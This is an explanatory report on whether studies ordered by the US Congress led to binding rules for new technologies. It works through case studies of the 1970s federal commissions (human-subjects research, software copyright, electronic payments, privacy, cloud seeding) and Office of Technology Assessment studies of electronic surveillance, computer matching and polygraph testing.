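# Do Studies Ordered by Congress Lead to Rules for New Technologies?

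## What a mandated study is, and how to tell whether it led to a rule

A mandated study is a study or report that a legislature orders from a government agency, a commission or an outside body. The United States Congress has often ordered one when a new technology raised questions that its members were not ready to settle by law. The subjects included computers and electronic payments in the 1970s, and later genetics, the internet and drones. Artificial intelligence has been a frequent subject since 2018.

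Such a study can serve two purposes. Lawmakers may want facts before they legislate, in which case the study is an early stage of regulation. Or they may disagree about whether to regulate, and a study is the most they can agree to pass. *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020), by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's non-partisan research staff, notes that a report can help start new legislation and that a reporting requirement can be a compromise between members who disagree. One way to tell the two apart afterwards is to look for a binding rule, meaning a statute or agency regulation that imposes enforceable duties. Guidance and voluntary standards do not count, however many companies adopt them.

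### How Congress orders a study

Congress's firmest way to order a study is to write the order into a statute. *Strategies for Identifying Reporting Requirements and Submitted Reporting to Congress* (Marchsteiner, 2021) explains that a reporting requirement in a statute legally binds the agency it names. Many of these orders are in very large laws, such as the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law that also contains most federal provisions on AI.

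Congress can also put the order in a committee report, a document in which a committee explains a bill and tells agencies what it expects of them. Neither chamber votes on the report and the president does not sign it, so by itself it has no legal force. The Congressional Research Service's *Regular Appropriations Acts* gives an example. In 2013 Congress gave the FBI $500,000 to review how it had carried out the recommendations of the commission on the September 11 attacks. The instruction to report its findings to the appropriations committees appeared only in the explanatory statement that accompanied the law. When private plaintiffs sued, arguing that the FBI's report had left out evidence, a federal court found that the FBI had no duty to submit a report at all. A committee's text does have legal effect if the statute itself incorporates it in clear enough words.

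A study ordered in a committee report is still a mandated study, even though nobody can enforce the order in court. Agencies tend to comply because the committees that write these instructions also control their money. For example, the U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA) keeps a table of congressional directives and their deadlines, including a House committee's instruction to submit an execution plan for every new initiative within 120 days.

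Finally, a committee can ask for a study without passing a law, which is called a requested study. Most of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which studied technology for Congress until it lost its funding in 1995, began this way. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, does studies that come through all of these routes and also accepts requests from individual members.

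Congress most often assigns reports to cabinet secretaries. It also sets up temporary commissions, such as the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which it created in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019. Outside scientists can do the work under contract. In a 2017 weather law, for example, Congress told the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to use the National Academy of Sciences where necessary and practicable. Who does the study affects what can happen next, because an agency may already have the power to regulate the technology it studies, while a commission can only make recommendations and has usually disbanded by the time anyone acts on them.

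### How many studies there are

Nobody knows how many studies Congress orders. The best-known recent figure is the Congressional Research Service's count of 3,359 reporting requirements enacted by the 115th Congress (2017–2018). Its staff searched every public law from that Congress for subsections that contained both a word such as "report", "study" or "plan" and a word such as "Congress" or "committee". They then read each result to check that it required someone to give Congress information, and left out language that only amended an existing requirement. Two omnibus spending acts and two National Defense Authorization Acts contained more than half of the requirements.

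The figure is easy to misread as a number of studies. It covers four kinds of document:

- notifications, such as the Navy's written notice that it is waiving a limit on a ship's time overseas;
- descriptive reports of what an agency has done or spent;
- plans for reaching some goal;
- studies and evaluations of a problem.

This report covers only the last of these, and its share of the total is unknown. Notifications were especially common in the spending acts, which supplied a large part of the count.

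The figure of 3,359 is too low in other respects. A keyword search misses orders with unusual wording, and this one also skipped orders that appeared only in a committee report and orders to publish a report if they did not name Congress as a recipient. The Service warned that patterns from these two years might not hold for other years. The number of requirements also differs from the number of reports, because an annual requirement produces a report every year, while one that depends on some event may never produce any. Marchsteiner adds that a single sentence of statute can oblige an agency to do several things, so the total depends on how one counts.

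There is no complete inventory to check the figure against. GAO concluded in 1981 that an exact count was "virtually impossible". Since 1822, House rules have called for a list of reports owed to Congress, but the list leaves out reports owed to committees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proposed Changes to Statutory Process for Reexamination of Congressional Reporting Requirements* (2024). That gap is large because most of the requirements in the 2017–2018 count were owed to committees. *Interview with Dave Zvenyach*, published by the Congressional Data Coalition, a group that promotes open data about Congress, puts the number of omissions at many thousands.

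A second official record began in 2022, when Congress told agencies to send copies of many mandated reports to the Government Publishing Office for a public collection. For the Congressional Data Coalition's *Who is complying with the CMRA?* (2026), Zvenyach's project compared the 1,057 reports then in the collection with the 3,297 mandates on the House list. It found no matching mandate for 395 of the reports (37%), though every report in the collection is by definition mandated. Some of these are probably errors in the matching, which relied partly on a language model. The firmest finding is that in 68 cases, the legal citation given with the report appears nowhere in the House list.

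As a result, nobody can draw a random sample of technology studies ordered by Congress and count how many led to rules. Researchers have to work from individual cases and then ask how typical they are.

### From study to rule

Between an order for a study and a rule that people must obey there are roughly six steps:

1. Congress orders the study.
2. The agency, commission or outside body delivers it.
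3. Its authors recommend binding action.
4. Congress takes up a bill, or an agency begins a rulemaking.
5. The bill becomes law, or the agency issues a final rule.
6. The rule survives challenge in the courts and in Congress.

The third step is often neglected. A study may conclude that existing law is enough, or that it is too early to regulate. If no rule follows, Congress has taken the study's advice rather than ignored it.

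The fourth and fifth steps involve rulemaking, the process by which a US agency issues a regulation. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* describes the standard sequence under the Administrative Procedure Act. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with the proposed terms and the legal authority for them. It then takes public comments, typically for at least 30 days. After reading the comments, it publishes the final rule with its responses and a statement of the rule's basis and purpose. In most cases, the rule cannot take effect for another 30 days.

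These are minimum periods, and most of the work happens outside them. The White House's regulatory review office examines every "significant" rule twice, first as a proposal and again in final form. Agencies must show that the benefits of the costliest rules justify their costs, and the office also checks whether a rule fits the president's policy. An agency may therefore accept a study's recommendation and draft a rule that never gets past this review.

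Agencies can skip the comment stage when it would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* covers 128 major rules that agencies issued using such shortcuts between January 2013 and January 2025, 55 of which concerned COVID-19. An agency will seldom face that kind of emergency when Congress has allowed a year or more for a study of the technology.

An agency also needs legal authority before it can do any of this. It can regulate a danger identified by a study only if Congress has given it the power by statute, and a court can strike down a rule that goes beyond that power. For new technologies this is often the hard part, since the statute may be decades older than the technology. Until 2024, courts deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024, in a decision covered by the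 Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. Where the authority is doubtful, a study's recommendation has to go back to Congress for a second statute, which is generally much slower than a rulemaking.

A final rule can still be overturned. Apart from lawsuits, the main danger is the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets Congress cancel a recent rule by simple majorities and with the president's signature, and bars the agency from issuing a similar rule afterwards. Brugger (2026), in *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law*, reports that Congress used it to cancel one rule in the law's first two decades, 16 in President Trump's first term, three under President Biden and 22 in 2025. These add up to 42, the total in Ballotpedia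 (2025). Agencies publish thousands of rules each year, so few are cancelled this way, but the risk is concentrated on rules from the last months of a presidency, when the other party is about to take over. If a study arrives late in a president's term, a rule based on it can therefore be cancelled soon after the term ends.

### Four types of mandate

Orders for studies differ most in what they require anyone to do after the study is finished. The clauses in the table are invented examples, all about delivery robots on public pavements.

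| Type | Invented clause | Position once the study is due |
|---|---|---|
| Study-only mandate | "Within one year the Secretary shall submit to Congress a report on the safety of delivery robots." | The mandate ends on delivery. Any rule needs a fresh decision. |
| Response duty | "Within 90 days of receiving the report, the Secretary shall publicly accept or reject each recommendation." | An official must answer by a deadline, but the answer can be no. |
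| Linked rule | "Within 18 months of the report, the Secretary shall issue a final regulation on the safety of delivery robots." | The agency must regulate. |
| Default trigger | "From 1 January 2030 no person shall operate a delivery robot on a public pavement, unless the Secretary has reported to Congress that such robots are safe." | The restriction takes effect unless the study arrives in time and clears the technology. |

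The types differ in whom delay hurts. Under a study-only mandate, inaction leaves the technology unregulated, which suits anyone who opposes a rule. Under a linked rule, an agency that fails to act breaks the law, and courts can order it to take action that it has unreasonably delayed. Under a default trigger, the makers and users of the technology need the study finished.

Congress also uses a milder kind of pressure that resembles a default trigger. In the NDAA for fiscal year 2018, it barred the Army from spending more than half of that year's money for upgrading its M113 vehicles until it delivered a strategy for them. Such a clause pushes an agency to deliver its report but does not restrict a technology, so it is not a default trigger in the sense used here.

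### Counting the cases

Each case in the sections that follow has two waiting times. The first starts when Congress orders the study, or when a committee asks for it, and the second starts when the authors deliver it. Both end when the president signs the resulting statute or the agency publishes the final rule. The first is how long the public waited after Congress chose to study the question. The second leaves out the time spent on the study, which can be long if the report is late.

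A rule counts as traced to a study if its official record relies on the study or if the rule adopts the study's recommendations. For a regulation, the record is mainly the statement of basis and purpose that the agency publishes with it. For a statute, it is the findings in the text and the committee reports on the bill. A rule that came after a study but meets neither test counts only as having followed it.

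This test is rough. Citing a study is easy, and officials may cite one to support a rule they had already decided to write. A study's recommendation may also have been circulating widely before the study made it. The test can also miss a study's influence, and those errors are harder to see, because a report can change the minds of the staff who draft a bill without the record showing it. "Traced" therefore means that there is documentary evidence of a connection, which is weaker than showing that the rule would not otherwise exist. For linked rules, Congress had already decided that there would be a rule when it ordered the study, so the study can affect the rule's content and timing but can hardly be the reason it exists.

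Every case closes with a case line that gives the date ordered, the date delivered, the type of mandate, the binding result and its date, the years elapsed on each clock, and whether the rule was traced or merely followed. For an imaginary study of delivery robots it might read:

*Ordered March 2010; delivered June 2012; study-only; final rule May 2016; 6.2 years from order, 3.9 from delivery; traced.*

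If there is no rule, the line reads "none by December 2026". That is close to a final answer for an old study but means little yet for one delivered in 2025.

Two other mistakes make studies look more effective than they are. The first is crediting a study with a rule that was already under way. Suppose an agency proposes safety standards for delivery robots in January, Congress orders a study of the robots in June, and the agency issues the final standards a year after the study appears. The agency began work on the rule before Congress ordered the study, so the study didn't prompt the rule, even though the timing suggests it did and the agency may well cite it. To check for this, a reader can look for the first published proposal or the first bill. If that is older than the order, the study can at most have changed the rule, sped it up or slowed it down.

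The other mistake is relying on the successes people remember. Histories of a famous law mention the study that led to it, while a study that led to nothing may survive only as an entry in a committee's files, or not at all. *How Are Reporting Requirements Submitted to Congress?* (Marchsteiner, 2021) notes that for some reports, it is easier to confirm that Congress received them than to find a copy. Cases collected from histories of regulation will therefore include too many successes. Looking deliberately for studies that led to nothing helps, but researchers can include only those they have heard of, so the share of successes they calculate is still more likely to be too high than too low.

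## The study commissions of the 1970s: research ethics, software, electronic payments and privacy

In the second half of 1974, Congress created four temporary commissions to study problems raised by new technology. They dealt with experiments on people, electronic payments, copyright in computer programs, and the records that organisations keep on individuals. In 1976 Congress ordered a fifth study, on weather modification, which mostly meant seeding clouds to produce rain or snow. All four commissions led to some binding law, but the weather study led to none. Congress did not adopt most of the privacy commission's proposals.

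### Research on human subjects

In July 1972 newspapers revealed that government doctors had left Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis for forty years to follow the course of the disease. Members of Congress were also worried about experiments on aborted fetuses. In response, Congress' *National Research Act* (1974) created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. The secretary of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) chose its eleven members, exactly five of whom had to be researchers who had worked with human subjects. The commission's main task was to identify the ethical principles that should govern such research. It also had to report on particular groups, including fetuses, children, prisoners and people in mental institutions, and on psychosurgery (brain surgery to change behaviour or emotions).

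The commission could only advise, but two clauses in the Act gave its advice unusual force. One was a moratorium on funding some fetal research. The House had voted 354 to 9 to permanently ban federal funding for research on a fetus that was outside the uterus and had a beating heart. The Senate's ban was temporary and covered research connected with abortion. Under the compromise, HEW could not fund research on a living fetus before or after an induced abortion, except to help that fetus survive, until the commission had made its recommendations. As with a default trigger, researchers needed the study finished, but this ban would then end whatever the commission recommended.

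The other clause required the secretary to respond to each recommendation. The secretary had 60 days to publish it for comment and another 180 days to decide whether to adopt it, and had to publish reasons for any refusal. If the secretary accepted a recommendation, HEW had to act on it as quickly as feasible.

The commission delivered its fetal research report on 21 May 1975, and HEW issued binding regulations 79 days later, on 8 August. HEW published the commission's recommendations 19 days late, but in the same issue of the Federal Register as the finished rules.

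HEW could move this fast because it had already started. In May 1974, before the Act passed, it announced plans to propose extra protection for vulnerable research subjects, and it published its proposal on fetuses that August. The study therefore changed a rule that was already under way. HEW's *Protection of Human Subjects* (1975), the notice that contained the regulations, calls the commission's findings "the best possible judgment on the matter". The department adopted the commission's definitions almost as written and dropped its own plan for separate committees to monitor consent. It departed from the commission's advice in two main ways. The commission would have allowed some research if the father did not object, whereas HEW generally required his consent. HEW also allowed research into keeping alive fetuses that were too immature to survive, reasoning that such work had helped doctors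 save smaller and smaller babies.

*Fetal research: ordered July 1974; delivered May 1975; response duty, with a moratorium until delivery; final rule August 1975; 1.1 years from order, 0.2 from delivery; traced.*

The commission's later reports took longer to have an effect. The most important was about institutional review boards, the committees at universities and hospitals that must approve research on people before it starts. The commission surveyed board members, researchers and subjects at 61 institutions and proposed changes to the existing rules. HEW's *Protection of Human Subjects* (1978) published the report for comment on 30 November 1978. The 180-day deadline for a decision passed in late May 1979, and HEW proposed a rule on 14 August. It had not necessarily missed the deadline, because the secretary had to publish a decision only when refusing the recommendations. In the proposal,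 HEW (1979) said it had adopted them "for the most part".

The final rule was published on 26 January 1981 by the department, which had become the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). HHS had rejected one of the commission's main recommendations, that review boards approve all human research at an institution, whoever funded it. The 1979 proposal had included this requirement for institutions that received the department's research money. More than 500 people and organisations commented on the proposal. Nearly 100 addressed this requirement, and most of them opposed it. HHS (1981) said it dropped the idea because of the breadth of the objections and its lawyers' advice that the 1974 Act contained no clear mandate for it. Social scientists had also complained that rules written for medicine did not suit surveys and interviews. The final rule, which is traced to a study on protecting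 research subjects, exempted most of their work and so covered less research than the rule it replaced.

*Review boards and consent: ordered July 1974; delivered September 1978; response duty; final rule January 1981; 6.5 years from order, 2.4 from delivery; traced.*

Results for the other groups were mixed. HHS did not issue final rules on children until 1983. It proposed rules for people in mental institutions in November 1978 but never finished them, and it did little with the psychosurgery report. OTA's *Biomedical Ethics in U.S. Public Policy*, a 1993 paper on federal ethics commissions, attributes the quick action in 1975 to the department's duty to respond, but adds that this duty seemed to work only while the commission existed. The department began to ignore it after the commission disbanded in 1978. The moratorium may also explain the difference, because it applied only to fetal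 research. In 1975 both scientists and opponents of that research were waiting for an answer, and no later report had comparable pressure behind it.

The 1975 regulations also led to an unplanned ban on department funding for research on in vitro fertilisation. They required an ethics board to review each proposal before the department could fund it. The commission had recommended a national review body, but had made no recommendation on in vitro fertilisation. The department set up the board in 1978 and disbanded it in 1980 without changing the rule, which left no way to fund the research. OTA found that scientists held back more than 100 grant applications between 1980 and 1987 because no board existed to review them.

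### Copyright in computer programs

The commission on software, CONTU, came out of a dispute that threatened a much larger bill. Congress was replacing the Copyright Act of 1909, and the House passed a new version in 1967 that did not deal directly with computers. People who wanted to load books and articles into computer retrieval systems asked for a three-year moratorium on liability for copyright infringement. CONTU later recounted that authors and publishers had made clear they would try to stop the whole bill if it contained one. Senator John McClellan's compromise left the law on computer uses unchanged and had a commission study the matter.

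President Ford signed the law creating the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU) on 31 December 1974. Section 117 of the Copyright Act of 1976 then froze the law on computer uses, giving copyright owners neither more nor fewer rights over those uses than they had under the old law. Congress intended to keep, change or remove the section on CONTU's advice.

Levine, who had been the commission's executive director, described its work in *Testimony of Arthur J. Levine Before the House of Representatives*. Authors and publishers had four seats, users of copyrighted works had four, and members of the general public had four. The commission held 23 meetings and hearings, heard more than 100 witnesses and delivered its report on 31 July 1978.

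CONTU's *Final Report* contained a draft of a new section 117 that let customers copy or adapt a program as far as they needed to use it, and make backups. CONTU reasoned that loading a program into a computer makes a copy of it. Once Congress repealed the freeze, a customer who had lawfully obtained a program could therefore infringe copyright by running it, and the copyright owner could force the customer to stop "for good reason or none at all". John Hersey, a novelist who represented authors on the commission, dissented. He wanted Congress to state that copyright did not cover programs in the form that operates a computer.

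Congress passed the draft on 12 December 1980 as one section of a law mainly about patents. The Copyright Office's *Copyright Law Amended Regarding Computer Programs* (1981) reprinted the enacted version, which can be compared with the commission's:

| Provision | CONTU's draft, 1978 | Enacted text, 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a computer program | Statements or instructions that a computer uses, directly or indirectly, to produce a particular result | Identical |
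| Who may copy or adapt | "the rightful possessor of a copy" | "the owner of a copy" |
| Permitted purposes | Running the program on a machine; backup copies | Identical |
| Passing copies on | Exact copies only together with all rights in the program; adaptations only with the copyright owner's permission | Identical |

Congress did not explain the one change, which proved important. Software companies usually license copies rather than sell them, so many customers lawfully possess a program without owning their copy. In 1993 a federal appeals court held that a computer repair firm infringed copyright when it switched on a customer's machine and the operating system loaded into memory. The customers were licensees, so section 117 did not protect them. In 1998 Congress added an exception for repairs but kept the word "owner".

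The link between the study and the statute is unusually clear, because Congress copied nearly all of the study's text and Levine testified that the 1980 bill embodied the commission's recommendations. However, the Copyright Office had accepted programs for registration since 1964, and the amendment settled doubts about this existing practice.

*Ordered December 1974; delivered July 1978; study-only, with the law frozen in the meantime; statute December 1980; 5.9 years from order, 2.4 from delivery; traced.*

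### Electronic payments

Cash machines, card payments in shops and the direct deposit of wages were new in the early 1970s, and the law on cheques did not fit them. Congress created the National Commission on Electronic Fund Transfers on 28 October 1974. Its 26 members included the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the heads of other bank regulators, or their delegates (U.S. Code, 2011). *Checks and Balances*, a history of the commission, describes an influx of letters from the public (Vidan, 2020).

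The commission published its final report, *EFT in the United States* (1977), three years to the day after the law that created it. It had made more than 100 specific recommendations, mostly about consumers. In most of the 100-plus, it did not ask Congress to act. Some were for regulators, and others advised against legislating yet, because the commission expected competition between banks to give customers what they wanted. It asked Congress to act on 18 broad issues. Twelve concerned consumers, including three on privacy. The others were about where banks could put terminals, whether competing banks had to share them, computer fraud, and monetary policy.

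Congress took the consumer issues first because they were the least controversial. By February 1978 a Senate committee was hearing testimony on two bills, and President Carter signed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act on 10 November. The Act gave customers a right to receipts, regular statements and the investigation of errors. It also limited their losses from theft, to at most $50 if they reported a lost card within two business days of noticing it was missing. Congress did not adopt the commission's proposal to make customers pay if the bank could prove that their negligence had contributed to the loss.

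The Act required the Federal Reserve to write detailed rules, known as Regulation E. The Federal Reserve issued the first part in March 1979 and the rest in time for May 1980, when the remaining sections of the Act took effect. Regulation E was not a linked rule in the sense used here, because Congress ordered it in this second statute, after reading the study, rather than in the law that created the commission.

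The commission had less success on questions that divided the financial industry. It wanted Congress to exempt terminals from the laws that restricted where banks could open branches, an important issue for banks and savings institutions competing for the same customers. Congress did not remove cash machines from the legal definition of a branch until 1996. For the roughly 15% of income recipients who had no account, the commission mainly proposed that Congress order another study.

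*Ordered October 1974; delivered October 1977; study-only; statute November 1978, first regulations March 1979; 4.0 years from order to the statute, 1.0 from delivery; traced.*

### Personal records

The Privacy Protection Study Commission was a compromise. In 1974 the Senate passed a bill that included a permanent commission to oversee the federal government's files on individuals. The House bill did not include one, and President Ford opposed the idea. Ford signed the Privacy Act on 31 December 1974, the same day as the CONTU law. The Privacy Act set rules for federal agencies and created a temporary commission, whose seven members had to consider whether similar rules should apply outside the federal government.

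The Privacy Protection Study Commission published its report, *Personal Privacy in an Information Society*, in July 1977. The report made 162 recommendations covering banks, credit cards, insurers, employers, hospitals, schools and tax records. The commission proposed separate changes for each kind of record, many of them amendments to existing statutes, rather than a single privacy law for the whole economy. It also proposed a permanent federal body to monitor privacy issues.

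One group of recommendations became federal law quickly. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Miller* that bank customers had no constitutional protection against the government obtaining their records from the bank. The commission recommended that Congress protect the records by statute. Congress did so in November 1978 with the Right to Financial Privacy Act, part of the same omnibus law as the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. The Act generally required federal investigators to notify customers and give them a chance to object in court. It did not bind state or local officials or private companies, and it was narrower than the commission's proposals. The commission deserves only part of the credit, because members of Congress had introduced bills on bank records before it existed and the Court's ruling gave them a new reason to act.

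The commission's other recommendations made little progress in Congress, which did not create the permanent body. President Carter proposed further privacy bills in 1979, but the House voted down the one on medical records the following year. General federal rules for medical records came only in December 2000, under a 1996 statute. The commission had also recommended a ban on lie detector tests by employers, and Congress barred most private employers from using them in 1988. The law closely matches the recommendation, but it is weak evidence of the commission's influence because it followed eleven years of separate campaigning and new research on lie detectors. Several states passed insurance privacy laws based on a model that drew heavily on the commission's work.

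*Ordered December 1974; delivered July 1977; study-only; statute on bank records November 1978, with most other recommendations not enacted; 3.9 years from order, 1.3 from delivery; traced for bank records only.*

### Weather modification

In October 1976 Congress passed the National Weather Modification Policy Act, which told the secretary of commerce to study weather modification and recommend a national policy and a research programme. Farmers, water districts and power companies were paying for cloud seeding, and people downwind sometimes complained that it took their rain. An advisory board finished its report, *The Management of Weather Resources*, in mid-1978. The report concluded that useful methods were achievable but would require a long and better-funded federal research effort.

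No federal system for licensing or controlling cloud seeding followed the study. Federal law does require weather modification activities to be reported to the Department of Commerce, but that duty comes from a 1971 statute that predates the study. Many states already licensed operators. Federal interest in the research faded in the 1980s, partly because scientists had trouble showing how much rain would have fallen without seeding. The same difficulty hindered regulation, since a regulator could hardly allocate rain, or compensate anyone for losing it, without measuring the effect of seeding.

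*Ordered October 1976; delivered June 1978; study-only; none by December 2026.*

### Why the results differed

A response duty at most speeds up an agency that is already willing to act and has someone watching it. The quickest rule came under a response duty, but the duty did not lead to rules on mental institutions. Congress acted on software, payments and bank records without such a duty, within two and a half years of each report.

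A narrow question seems to help more. The privacy commission had the broadest subject, and Congress enacted only a small piece of its programme. Congress enacted the consumer part of the payments report but did not settle the dispute over terminals. CONTU asked for one short section on computer programs and got it. However, it is easy to call a question narrow once it has been answered, and weather modification, also a fairly narrow subject, is a possible counterexample.

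Draft statutory text affected what the law said more than how soon it passed. CONTU supplied finished wording, which Congress took 2.4 years to pass, while the payments commission wrote most of its recommendations in ordinary prose and the electronic payments Act followed in one year. The ready-made text made it easy for Congress to adopt CONTU's answer, so the law differs from CONTU's draft mainly in a single word.

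Demand for legal certainty fits the five cases better. Software companies wanted to know that copyright covered their products, and their customers needed to run them without infringing. Fetal researchers could not get federal money for much of their work until the commission reported. Banks had less reason to want the consumer rules, but they were selling a new service to customers who did not know who would bear the loss if a card was stolen. Organisations holding medical and employment records could carry on comfortably under existing law, as could cloud seeders, who had state licences or needed none.

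The commissions also differed in who had the power to act on their advice. HEW could set conditions on its own research grants, so it could turn the ethics commission's advice into binding rules without a new statute. When the advice extended to research HEW did not fund, its lawyers doubted it had the authority, and the recommendation failed. The software, payments and privacy commissions had to persuade Congress, and each succeeded where the change was small or had few organised opponents.

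These explanations overlap, and five cases are too few to separate them. The sample is also biased towards studies that led to laws, since three of these commissions are well known largely because of the laws that followed.

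## Studies by the Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

The study commissions of the 1970s were temporary, but the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in October 1972, studied new technology for congressional committees for 23 years.

### How OTA worked

Members of Congress wanted their own experts, because most of the expert testimony they heard about a new technology came from the executive agencies that proposed to pay for it. The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 required OTA to give Congress early indications of the likely good and bad effects of technology, and of where the federal government might have to regulate it.

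The Act allowed OTA to start an assessment only at the request of a committee chair, its board, or its director after consulting the board, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. A chair could also make a request on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The board consisted of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, plus the director, who had no vote.

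The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) described the stages of a study in *The OTA Legacy*. Staff checked whether interest in the question was broad and bipartisan, and the board decided whether to go ahead. OTA then assembled an advisory panel of experts and interested parties, which met two or three times and did not have to agree. Staff and contractors did the research, outside reviewers read the draft, and the board authorised its release. A full assessment took one to two years. OTA produced about 750 documents in total, including background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings, so the number of full assessments was much smaller.

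OTA set out options for Congress without recommending any. This suited both an agency whose board was evenly split between the parties and many members of Congress. Jon Peha, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2006 that members often want a trustworthy account of their choices without being told what to do.

OTA did not make recommendations, which makes it hard to trace a rule to its work. Its lists of options could run from doing nothing to creating a new regulator, so almost any law would match one of them. Evidence of OTA's influence has to come from the law's official record, or from a provision that deals with a specific problem OTA had found. The absence of a law does not show that OTA had no influence, since a committee may have read its work and sensibly decided not to legislate. A committee that asks for a study is also already interested in the subject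 and may be preparing a bill, so a law might have followed without the study.

### Electronic surveillance

The federal wiretap law of 1968 protected only conversations that a person could overhear, and only if a common carrier such as a telephone company transmitted them. It did not clearly cover e-mail, data sent between computers, or mobile phone calls. In 1984 Senator Patrick Leahy asked the attorney general whether the law protected e-mail. The Justice Department answered that it protected e-mail only where people had a reasonable expectation of privacy, which was not always clear. The Senate Judiciary Committee, in its report *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986), dates the start of the legislation to this exchange.

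The first House bill followed on 1 October 1984, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986*, a list of the documents behind the law. Identical bills were introduced in both chambers on 19 September 1985. OTA published its study the next month, and the summary mentioned the bills. One of the two committees that had requested the study was the House subcommittee chaired by Robert Kastenmeier, who had sponsored the House bills.

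The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) sent questions to the main parts of the federal government for *Electronic Surveillance and Civil Liberties* (1985). Of the 142 that replied, 35 were using or planning to use some form of electronic surveillance, and six of those named e-mail. OTA identified five points at which someone could intercept an e-mail, from the sender's terminal to the e-mail company's stored copies, and found little or no legal protection at most of them.

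Members of Congress used these findings. The Senate committee cited OTA's conclusion that legal protection for e-mail was weak, but its history of the bill mentions the study only after the 1984 letter and the first bills. In the House debate of 23 June (Congressional Record, 1986), Kastenmeier said the bill had grown out of hearings and an OTA study, and he thanked three of OTA's staff by name, including Priscilla Regan, the study's principal author. Carlos Moorhead, the subcommittee's senior Republican, repeated OTA's list of gaps almost word for word. Thornton (1986), in *House Panel Votes to Modernize Curbs on Electronic Eavesdropping*, had earlier reported the subcommittee's vote in the Washington Post, along with OTA's warning that surveillance technology had outpaced the law.

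The terms of the law came mostly from bargaining. In March 1986 the Justice Department told the subcommittee that it had serious concerns about several provisions. It then negotiated with the subcommittee and the affected industries, and the House passed the resulting bill in June. The department gained a longer list of crimes for which it could seek a wiretap and an easier way to follow suspects who kept changing telephones. The Senate later softened the penalties for people who picked up satellite broadcasts at home.

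Congress adopted OTA's options only in part. One option was to treat all telephone calls alike, but the Act protected mobile calls and left out the radio part of cordless ones. Another was to protect e-mail at every stage as strongly as first-class post, but the Act let the government get stored messages more easily once they were more than 180 days old. Newer ones required a warrant. OTA also listed a standard for hidden video cameras and a board to oversee government databases, and Congress adopted neither. President Reagan signed the Act on 21 October 1986.

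*Electronic surveillance: requested by two committees, with a first bill in October 1984; delivered October 1985; requested study; statute October 1986; 1.0 years from delivery; traced, for a bill already under way.*

### Computer matching

The surveillance study was the first part of a larger assessment of how the federal government used computers. A later part dealt with computer matching, in which an agency compares two sets of records to find people who appear in both. For example, it might compare the government's payroll with a list of people who had defaulted on student loans. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally barred agencies from using personal information for a new purpose without consent, but it exempted any "routine use" compatible with the original purpose, and agencies interpreted this exemption broadly.

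In *Electronic Record Systems and Individual Privacy* (June 1986), the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) concluded that new uses of computers had eroded the Privacy Act's protections. Agencies promoted computer matching of records as a way to save money, but only three of 37 had compared its costs and benefits beforehand, and four had done so afterwards. Agencies checked the quality of only about 13% of their record systems. Individuals could hardly protect themselves, because they often did not know that their records had been matched. Possible responses included amending the Privacy Act and setting up a permanent data protection board, an idea the privacy commission had put forward in 1977.

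Here too, a member of Congress had taken up the issue before the study appeared. Senator William Cohen, who led a subcommittee of the Senate committee that requested the assessment, had held hearings on matching in 1982, and he introduced a bill later in 1986. Congress passed the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act in 1988, and President Reagan signed it on 18 October. The Act requires agencies to sign a written agreement before most matches and to estimate the costs and benefits. Before an agency cuts anyone's payments because of a match, it must check the information independently and let the person contest it. Each participating agency must also have a data integrity board.

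These boards consist of the agency's own officials, so they are far from independent regulators. Congress also left out computer profiling, which OTA had examined in the same study. The cost-benefit requirement is the best sign of OTA's influence because it addresses a failing that OTA had measured. It is only moderate evidence, though, since Cohen's hearings had already examined many of the same issues.

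*Computer matching: requested by two committees; delivered June 1986; requested study; statute October 1988; 2.3 years from delivery; traced, on the match between findings and provisions.*

### Polygraph tests

A polygraph, or lie detector, records a person's breathing, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The examiner infers from the responses whether the person is lying. On 3 February 1983 the House Committee on Government Operations asked OTA to review the scientific evidence for such tests. The Reagan administration wanted to use them more widely to investigate leaks and to screen employees who handled highly classified information. The committee limited the review to scientific validity, so OTA's staff did not consider privacy or ethics.

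The Office of Technology Assessment's *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) came out in November, nine months after the request. Federal agencies had carried out about 23,000 tests in 1982, up from about 7,000 in 1973. OTA concluded that no single figure could describe the test's accuracy, because accuracy depended on the examiner, the questions and the purpose. It found meaningful evidence of validity only for investigations of specific crimes, and even that evidence had serious limits. It found only four relevant studies of screening, none of which had tested the uses that the administration proposed.

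The request was about federal employees, but the study affected them only briefly, if at all. Congress had already blocked the Defense Department's plans until April 1984, before OTA finished. The White House suspended the polygraph part of its leaks directive in early 1984. From 1985, however, Congress let the Defense Department screen staff with polygraphs, up to a set number of tests each year.

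The lasting law, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, applied to private employers instead. President Reagan signed it on 27 June 1988. It bars most private employers from using polygraph tests to screen job applicants or staff, but they may still ask an employee to take a test while investigating a specific theft or similar loss, subject to conditions. The Act follows OTA's distinction between screening and investigating particular incidents, and supporters of the ban cited OTA's work. But Congress exempted federal, state and local government altogether, though OTA's doubts about screening applied to them just as much. Security agencies valued the test and had influence in Congress. The Labor Department issued interim rules under the Act in October 1988 and final ones in March 1991.

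OTA's study contributed to the ban, as did the privacy commission's 1977 recommendation, trade union campaigns and the restrictions that many states had already passed.

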